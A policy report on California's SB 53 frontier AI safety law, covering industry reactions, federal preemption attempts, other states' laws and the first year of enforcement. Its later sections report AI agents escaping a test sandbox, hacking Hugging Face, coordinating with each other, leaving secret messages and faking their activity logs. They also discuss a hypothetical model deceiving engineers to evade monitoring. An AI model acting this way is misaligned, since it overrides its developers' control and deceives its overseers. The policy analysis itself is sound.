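| Chamber of Progress | Opposed from spring 2024 | Opposed, letter of July 2025 | None |
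| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Requested a veto, letter of 22 August 2024 | None known | Unknown |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed, floor alert of 23 August 2024 | Oppose unless amended, joint letter of September 2025 | Less opposed |
| Dean Ball | Opposed, podcast of October 2024 | Approved with reservations, September 2025 | Towards support |
| Neil Chilson | No statement from 2024 known; critical in a 2025 post | Opposed, post of September 2025 | Unknown |
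| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed, commentary of August 2024 | None known; co-led the governor's working group | Unknown |

Nobody in the table moved towards opposition, unless Musk's silence on SB 53 counts. He had supported SB 1047, which was stricter, so he had no obvious reason to dislike SB 53. Because of his lawsuit against OpenAI, an endorsement would have helped the company argue that he was behind the bill, but there is no evidence that this was why he kept quiet.

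### Why was the reaction milder?

Wiener says positions changed because SB 53 dropped liability. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview after the signing, he called SB 1047 a liability law, said "that didn't fly", and described SB 53 as a transparency law. His explanation fits Meta's shift well. As Ball pointed out in 2024, OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT, but Meta can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Liability for misuse was therefore a bigger threat to Meta than to OpenAI, and Meta's tone improved once liability was dropped.

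Liability explains less about the other companies' positions. Anthropic wanted it, and Kwon's letter never mentioned it. Andreessen Horowitz and Chamber of Progress attacked it in SB 1047 but still criticised SB 53, which left it out. Lawmakers also dropped other duties, such as shutdown capability, outside audits and customer checks. Together with the removal of liability, these changes account for Anthropic's endorsement, Ball's approval and Meta's cautious praise. They probably explain Google's silence too, since the company already published most of what SB 53 requires.

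SB 53's lighter treatment of startups explains Y Combinator's response better than anyone else's. Y Combinator campaigned on behalf of startups in 2024 and appears to have said nothing of its own about SB 53. But the lobbying group it helped launch still criticised the law, and a16z kept warning that regulation would squeeze startups out. The revenue threshold can't explain why Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 53 less than SB 1047, because all three are far above it.

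Newsom's working group probably mattered most to Newsom, who could hardly veto a bill based on advice he had requested. Wiener said that two of the group's members had opposed SB 1047, and Transformer named Li as an opponent. This made the group's recommendation of disclosure harder to dismiss as the view of AI safety campaigners. The group's report also changed how the trade associations argued, since they could now quote it in support of particular amendments.

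The report did not change the companies' positions, though. Anthropic and Ball had supported disclosure before the group existed. Industry groups accepted the report only where it suited them. It recommended outside verification, for example, but the Business Software Alliance still opposed the audits that SB 53 would have required from 2030.

Wiener also consulted the companies. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) reports that he wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in July 2025 to ask for suggestions, and that most executives then stayed neutral. His spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and TechNet said it would drop its opposition if lawmakers made further changes. Consultation explains OpenAI's response less well,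 since a month after Wiener's letter the company asked Newsom to let it satisfy California's requirements through other agreements.

But Wiener had asked for advice on SB 1047 as well. He said he published an outline in 2023 and texted it to investors and technology executives, but "you could hear a pin drop". He also sent a draft to people who called it reasonable and later opposed it. In his July 2024 letter, he wrote that Y Combinator was among the first he approached, and that neither the firm nor a16z had sent detailed proposals. If Ball is right that Wiener long refused to change the core of SB 1047, the main change in 2025 was his willingness to give up the provisions companies disliked most.

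Some opponents had also turned to Congress and elections. This describes a16z, which backed a $100 million network of super PACs in August 2025, and Meta, which praised SB 53 while setting up its own super PAC. But companies can fund super PACs and still lobby in Sacramento, and opponents had more reason to fight SB 53 after the US Senate rejected the proposed freeze on state AI laws on 1 July. Chamber of Progress and the other trade associations did keep fighting the bill.

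### Objections that outlived SB 1047

OpenAI's main argument, that AI rules should be national, applied equally to SB 1047 and SB 53, since both were state bills about frontier models. *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency* bills reported that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, was still calling for "clear, nationwide rules, not a patchwork" in 2025. Yet OpenAI, which had formally opposed SB 1047, registered no position on SB 53 and asked for exemptions. If state control had been its decisive objection, it should have opposed SB 53 just as formally.

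That partly answers thezvi's challenge. Both were state bills, yet OpenAI's behaviour changed, so the content of the bill probably mattered more to OpenAI than Kwon's letter suggested. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid another public fight while a trade association opposed the bill on its members' behalf.

SB 53's lighter content made much less difference to a16z. In its August 2024 letter, the firm argued that governments normally regulate technology once it reaches consumers, and that SB 1047 broke with this by regulating developers directly. It also argued that the bill violated the dormant Commerce Clause. The firm repeated both arguments in 2025, even though the perjury clause, the shutdown requirement and the liability, which had filled much of its letter, were all gone. It opposed SB 53 more quietly than SB 1047, but Wiener could probably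 have satisfied it only by not regulating model development at all.

The California Chamber of Commerce openly repeated one of its objections to SB 1047. In a joint letter of September 2025, it wrote that, "consistent with our position in SB 1047", small developers could build dangerous models that SB 53 would miss. In 2024 it had also argued that SB 1047 would harm startups and small businesses. These objections are hard to satisfy together, because exempting small developers to spare them the burden leaves some of the risk uncovered. A threshold based on what a model can do would come closest, since a small company would have duties only if its model was dangerous. The chamber asked for this kind of test in both years, so its position was at least coherent.

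Chamber of Progress opposed both bills, but for different reasons. In 2024 it said SB 1047 was unfair to startups with their own frontier models. SB 53 gives most of those startups lighter duties and no civil penalties, and the group then objected to penalties for missing paperwork. Both complaints may have been sincere, but addressing the first did not make the group any less opposed.

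## Why did both supporters and critics want a federal rule?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Andreessen Horowitz criticised it, but both thought Congress should write the main rules for frontier AI. They disagreed about federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Some parties wanted states to keep their laws until a federal one existed. Others would have overridden state laws and put either federal duties or very little in their place.

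Most of the supporters and critics who wanted a federal rule argued that it would prevent a patchwork of state laws. A frontier model is the same product in all 50 states, so 50 sets of rules would make its developer repeat similar work, and the strictest state could end up setting the rules for everyone. California accepted the same reasoning within its own borders, since SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

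### One incident, two states

New York's RAISE Act is a good test of the argument. The legislature passed it in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a much milder version that December.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
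| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Release of a risky model | No ban | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |

Suppose a developer covered by both laws discovers on 1 June that its model has deceived engineers to get around a monitoring system, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California would require a report by 16 June. The RAISE Act as passed would have required one in New York by 4 June. The developer could satisfy both laws by sending both states the same facts by 4 June. It would then have 12 fewer days to investigate than under California's law alone, although California lets developers amend a report later.

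If the developer missed both deadlines, it could face penalties of up to $1 million in California and $10 million in New York. If it did the same after a second incident, it could face up to another $1 million in California and $30 million in New York. New York would account for $40 million of the $42 million maximum total.

The paperwork itself would cost little. Suppose a full incident report takes 40 hours, each additional state's version takes 10 hours, and an hour costs $300. Reporting one incident to all 50 states would take 530 hours and cost $159,000, compared with $12,000 for a single federal report. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the difference is about 0.03% of revenue.

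The argument is stronger when states set different limits on what developers may do. As the Carnegie Endowment noted, the RAISE Act as passed would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks. Extra paperwork would not have satisfied that ban, so a developer would have had to keep the model out of New York or, more likely, delay or change it for the whole country. New York would in effect have set a national rule, even though developers could have obeyed it without breaking California's law.

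### New York and Illinois move closer to California

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had asked for changes to SB 53, published *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) before Hochul acted on the bill. The version she later agreed on with the legislature removed the release ban and most of the difference in penalties. In the example above, the maximum penalty for two missed reports in each state fell from $42 million to $6 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

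The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026. The bill requires independent checks of developers' key disclosures, a requirement that California lawmakers had removed from SB 53. A developer could probably use the same audit in every state that required one, as long as the states accepted the same auditors and standards.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, grouped these laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and saw signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. That makes the patchwork less of a problem than critics predicted in 2025. It also makes a federal law easier to write, because Congress can start from duties that several states already share.

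### What should happen to the state laws?

Anthropic wanted a federal transparency standard but thought state laws should stand until Congress passed one, so it had opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Amodei accepted in his June 2025 essay that a federal standard could later supersede state laws. He and the supporters of preemption therefore disagreed mainly about whether to block state laws before a federal standard existed.

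The order matters because state laws give companies a reason to negotiate. A developer facing different rules in California, New York and Illinois stands to gain from a single federal law, even one that imposes real duties. If Congress overrides the state laws first, that developer can simply oppose any federal duties proposed later.

Andreessen Horowitz came closest to wanting a federal override of state laws with few duties for developers in return. It supported the freeze, which contained no federal safety rules. By December 2025 the firm was also asking Congress for a transparency rule that would make developers publish basic facts about each model. That rule would require much less than SB 53's frontier AI framework.

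OpenAI's August 2025 request to Newsom would have let a federal testing agreement replace SB 53's public duties, but by July 2026 the company was promoting matching state laws as a model for Congress. This change put it closer to those who wanted a federal standard based on SB 53 to replace the state laws.

Meta did not say in its statements on SB 53 what Congress should do about state laws, but its super PACs for state elections suggest that it expected the states to remain important.

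### Ball's proposal and Leicht's case for a deal

Dean Ball published a draft federal law in autumn 2025 that offered each side something. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, much as SB 53 requires. In return, for three years states would have lost the power to regulate algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, AI disclosures and mental health uses of AI. Ball had ranked SB 53 among the mildest of California's new AI laws, so he was offering to apply rules he could accept nationwide to stop others he thought worse.

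Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer, supported the general idea soon afterwards in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. Leicht argued that AI safety advocates and their opponents in the technology industry were both about to lose influence. As AI entered people's lives, Leicht predicted, voters would worry about jobs and children, and politicians would respond to those fears. Neither side's knowledge of frontier models would matter much.

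Safety advocates had helped defeat the freeze by allying with unions and child safety groups, but Leicht doubted that this coalition would help them pass laws of their own. Every group had a reason to oppose a freeze that threatened its favourite policy, but a union that wanted a law on jobs had no similar reason to fight for rules on biological weapons. If frontier safety provisions were attached to a popular bill, an industry super PAC could get them removed without attacking the rest of the bill.

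Leicht therefore proposed accepting an override that would also cover some other state AI laws, in exchange for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier safety. He thought Ball's version would not be enough, because negotiating would damage safety groups' alliances and SB 53 did not seem to be in enough danger to justify that just to save it. He thought the federal law would need to include at least light testing before release or some minimal regulation of the developers themselves.

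Leicht also wrote that alarming incidents would not be enough to produce frontier safety laws. The events of 2026 partly contradict this. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described a remarkable shift in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyber capabilities in April, most visibly among Trump administration officials. By the summer, members of Congress were proposing federal duties stronger than the minimum Leicht had described. But Congress had not passed any of them, so safety advocates who preferred to wait had received better offers but still had no federal law.

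### Is SB 53 strong enough for the whole country?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours more AI regulation, called SB 53 a good first step for California but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. ARI objected mainly that the law has no systematic way to verify whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI expected the state to catch only fairly egregious violations.

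ARI also objected to the lack of minimum standards. A developer could announce that it did almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considered the risk unimportant. SB 53 would not by itself require a developer to reduce a serious danger it found in a model already in use.

Of ARI's arguments, the one about updating applies most specifically to Congress. California's Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and receives annual advice on SB 53's definitions, so it can correct an outdated threshold fairly quickly. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree on the change. If Congress copied SB 53 word for word and overrode state laws, the national law would be weaker than California's because it would be hard to update. ARI wanted a federal agency to have the power to change which models and developers the law covers, and to act quickly in an emergency.

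This objection is compatible with a deal like the one Leicht described. ARI opposed SB 53 as the final national standard, and a federal law could use the same framework but add audits and minimum standards.

### The attempts to override the states in 2025

The House of Representatives put the ten-year freeze into that year's budget bill. Senators tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze from the bill. Not all of the 99 opposed the freeze, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once it could not succeed.

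SB 53 gave supporters of preemption a new reason to try again. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported that the law immediately became a top target in Washington. In November, Republican leaders in Congress tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties opposed it.

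President Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for areas including child safety.

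An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. A leaked draft of the order had criticised SB 53 directly, but the final version named only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. SB 53 could still end up on the Commerce Department's list, which was to include laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The free-speech challenge that would most threaten SB 53 is also based on the argument that such compelled disclosure is unconstitutional.

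### The House bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), though Trump had signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity a few days earlier.

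The draft built on the state laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. State attorneys general could enforce the new national rules alongside the federal government. The draft and the bill that followed it in July also answered much of ARI's criticism:

| What SB 53 lacks, according to ARI | House proposals of 2026 |
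|---|---|
| Outside verification | Third-party audits, and ongoing assessments by licensed private organisations in the June draft |
| Minimum standards | Power for the Commerce Department to set them, in the June draft |
| A quick way to update the law | Power for the Commerce Department to change key definitions, in the June draft |
| Emergency response | A way for the government to halt deployment, in the July bill |

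In exchange, the June draft would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office gave two California examples: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. States would have kept their laws on how people deploy and use AI.

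The draft's effect on SB 53 was less clear. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would not override state frontier laws such as Illinois's. But SB 53 does regulate model development, so California would probably have enforced the federal version instead.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", which would stop states from adding stricter rules. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance as written.

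The sponsors narrowed the override of state law before they formally introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The override now covered only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and states kept their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, this change won the support of the consumer group Public Knowledge.

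The new bill also changed which developers would have the heaviest duties. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. This resembles the spending test Anthropic suggested in 2025, which could also cover a well-funded lab with little revenue.

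ARI still had serious objections. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson said the override would apply immediately, while the market for independent assessors would take years to develop. The delay would matter less in California, where SB 53 requires no audits, than in Illinois, which could lose its verification rule before a federal one worked. The override also no longer expired after three years. ARI added that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees would lose that protection and get no federal replacement.

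### The Senate talks and the midterms

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a bill that could have gone further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge such a decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

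Companies that wanted Congress to replace the states' rules might therefore have got a law closer to SB 1047, which would have banned releasing dangerous models, than to SB 53.

The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

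Democrats won that election, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that they planned to introduce many AI bills when they take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. At the start of December 2026, no federal law had replaced SB 53.

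The election makes a simple freeze on state laws much less likely in the new Congress. A federal standard that overrides some of them is still possible, because Trahan, a Democrat, is one of its main sponsors. Trump could veto a bill he considered too strict, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to enact it.

### Has anyone challenged SB 53 in court?

No company or federal agency is known to have sued to overturn SB 53 by early December 2026. xAI did sue California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the training data law, and Colorado in April 2026 over its AI law. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about training data that they may regard as a trade secret. SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets, and its maximum penalties are small, so a developer has less reason to pay for a long case or attract publicity.

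A developer could still challenge SB 53 as unconstitutional in its defence if the state tried to enforce the law. On 15 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the state relied on SB 53 in such a case, a constitutional challenge would be awkward for OpenAI, which now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported.

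## What has the law's first year shown about the predictions?

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026. In 2025 its supporters and critics had made five predictions that the first year could begin to test:

| Prediction | Made by | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The law would burden startups | Andreessen Horowitz, R Street Institute | Compliance costs at small companies |
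| Reports would become routine paperwork | Reason Foundation | Whether the reports tell officials or the public anything new |
| Secrets would leak | Trade associations | Leaks from published documents or state files |
| Companies would stop cutting back on safety and disclosure | Anthropic | Companies' commitments before and after January 2026 |
| More regulation would follow | Neil Chilson | New duties for developers |

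There is little evidence on most of these predictions. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and the law does not require anyone to measure what compliance costs.

### What the developers published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI models; and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. SB 53 makes only the frontier AI framework binding, so the state would probably find it much harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

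OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by their capabilities in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. By June 2026 it also had a Frontier Governance Framework. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares this newer document with Anthropic's and OpenAI's older policies and finds a common pattern, in which a company responds to a concern about a capability with thresholds, tests, safeguards and internal review, then discloses part of the result.

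Many other developers had frameworks before the law required them, so the existence of a framework in 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed anything. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The study scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. The scores, published in December 2025, provide a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect.

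Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites and do not have to file them with the state, which makes compliance hard to track. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her remark shows how little the Legislature knew about compliance seven months after the law took effect, but it is not evidence that anyone broke the law.

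### The Carnegie Endowment's report

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November, is the most detailed study of how California is implementing the law. Thirteen writers from Carnegie, universities and research groups explain why each component of the law matters and which trade-offs officials face in carrying it out. They wrote it to guide implementation rather than to grade developers.

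Singer and colleagues found that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become "serious, documented concerns". Models had exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, and they expected such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They considered several basic questions unresolved, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

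These open questions limit the conclusions we can draw about the paperwork prediction. If California hasn't decided how much detail it expects, a vague framework in 2026 may be due as much to a lack of guidance as to a developer's wish to say little.

Singer and colleagues called SB 53 a critical first step but wanted California to go further. They wanted the state to build up its capacity for outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

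They also wrote that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. That overstates what SB 53 does. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report.

Several contributors to the new report have a stake in the subject. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had worked on the 2025 report that inspired the law, so they were partly assessing their own idea. Cuéllar later joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the new report, later joined OpenAI. Another of the report's writers, Michael Chen, moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law.

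### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI in 2025, said that this rating required extra safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires measures to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these measures.

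OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

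The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

A court would first have to decide what the framework required on the day of the release. If the safeguards applied to every model with high cyber risk, a clarification in another document would probably not excuse OpenAI for omitting them. OpenAI could have changed the framework, as long as it published and justified the change within 30 days. Good faith would not necessarily be a defense either, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. But if the framework's wording was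 ambiguous, the state would struggle to show a violation.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public action on the complaint is known. The episode is still evidence against the prediction that disclosure would be mere paperwork, because The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its commitments and an account of the release. The episode also supports the trade associations' complaint about unclear standards, although in this case OpenAI had written the unclear standard itself.

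### Was the July 2026 containment failure reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models were looking for the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a message board being used to coordinate the agents, and 700 of them joined the attack. This is close to the kind of event SB 53's supporters had worried about, but OpenAI apparently had no duty to report it to California.

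SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and an event has to fit only one of them. Three involve actual harm. The fourth, deception of the developer, has several conditions that must all be true. Checked against the definition, the July incident looks like this:

| Condition in SB 53 | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| The incident involves a frontier model | Unconfirmed for the internal model mainly responsible |
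| *First kind:* access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, causing death or injury | Not met |
| *Second kind:* harm from a catastrophic risk | Not met: no deaths, and limited financial loss |
| *Third kind:* loss of control, causing death or injury | Not met: control arguably lost, but nobody hurt |
| *Fourth kind:* the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Probably met |
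| ...outside a test designed to provoke that deception | Probably met |
| ...in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

LawAI noted that it is unclear from public data whether the internal model mainly responsible had crossed the law's computing threshold for frontier models. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the conditions for the fourth kind of incident one at a time. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but saw no public evidence in July that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Such evidence came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

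SB 53 excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion did not obviously apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The deciding question is therefore whether the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking skills can make a model's actions more harmful, but so can most improvements in AI, and a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control, and the agents did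 both. A developer could reasonably have decided either way, and the law leaves the first decision to the developer.

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their evidence of faked logs, and it is not known whether the office has looked at the question again.

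If the incident had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered it. A report would have been due by 5 August if discovery were dated to 21 July, when the company announced its models' role. But OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The Business Software Alliance had warned of this uncertainty about "discovery" in 2025, though it expected too many reports rather than too few.

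California might not have learned much from a report anyway, because the law requires only a few basic facts. OpenAI's public account included more than that. The company also informed European regulators about the incident, according to LawAI, although it is unclear whether EU law required this. It did not tell them about an incident in May, when its agents flooded a software package registry.

Senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. That is plausible, because SB 1047 did not make reporting depend on physical injury. But it did require an incident to have demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so lawyers could have had a similar argument over it. The bill's annual audits, which would have begun in 2026, might have made more difference than its reporting rule.

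### Penalties and investigations

No court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His best-known AI case at the time concerned sexually explicit images made with xAI's chatbot, and SB 53 does not cover such images.

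Bonta later opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report, he said he was watching whether the industry complied with consumer protection, data security, privacy and other laws. He also had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring that included security commitments. The state therefore had other ways to act against OpenAI when SB 53's reporting rule did not apply.

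Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI is only weeks old, too recent to count as a test of SB 53's penalties. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but older consumer protection laws may also cover such statements.

### Startups, paperwork and secrets

Nobody appears to have published data on what SB 53 costs startups, but the available evidence gives little support to the prediction that the law would hurt them. The known complaint of a breach was about OpenAI, and the state cannot fine a smaller developer for failing to publish a report.

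At least one free-market think tank was fairly positive about the law after a year. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which examined the laws in California, New York and Illinois, called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. But no one has yet measured indirect costs, such as those startups face when customers ask them for safety documents the law does not require them to produce. A year is also too short to see whether growing companies avoid crossing the $500 million revenue threshold.

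The Reason Foundation feared that the summaries on internal use would create "bureaucratic sludge". Outsiders cannot check whether they have, because the summaries are confidential. LawAI identified a different weakness. A developer has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns about the most capable models by assessing its internal models less thoroughly. Doing so would also reduce the paperwork that worried the Reason Foundation.

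The annual summary due in January may not settle the matter, because it will cover only events that meet the law's definition. If it contains no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had none, failed to report them, or had incidents that fell outside the rules, like the one in July. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Mission Local listed 2026 incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and another at OpenAI, that SB 53 did not cover.

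No secrets are known to have leaked through SB 53 either, but this is weak evidence of safety. The state has not said how many reports and summaries it holds, and a foreign intelligence service that copied them would try to leave no trace. The act requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other parts of government.

So far, critics have criticised the secrecy more than any leak. LawAI objected that officials are allowed to share incident reports within government but not with other developers that may have the same flaw. Officials have no authority to share the summaries on internal use at all, so a warning in one might never reach the people best placed to act on it.

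### Did companies stop cutting back?

The evidence on Anthropic's prediction is discouraging. Anthropic had asked for a law partly so that competition would not push companies to relax their precautions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). KQED reported that the index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

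SB 53 allowed all of this, because it lets developers weaken their frameworks if they do so openly. The index is therefore evidence against the hope that disclosure would keep developers from weakening their safety commitments, but it does not contradict the narrower claim that a legal duty would stop them from withdrawing their documents altogether.

The finding is limited evidence about the law, because companies may have weakened some of the promises before January 2026, and nobody knows how far they would have weakened them without SB 53. A pause is also only one kind of commitment, and a company could drop it while improving its tests or security.

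Other safety measures did become stricter in 2026, though mostly after something had gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had better security. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate the July incident, which SB 53 did not require. But it limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which a regulator might most want to know.

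Scoring the same twelve companies again on the 65 criteria from December 2025 would be a better test of Anthropic's prediction. Lower scores would be hard to reconcile with the prediction, though higher scores would not prove that the law caused them.

### The auditor laws and the next round of rules

California passed further laws, as Chilson had expected. In September 2026 Newsom signed two of the bills that OpenAI had endorsed: SB 813, on approving organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, on registering AI auditors.

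Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to hire an auditor. Moses (2026) explained in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 is voluntary. It gives developers a modest incentive to get audited, because a court may consider the audit if someone later sues over harm from AI, but the audit does not decide the case. AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029.

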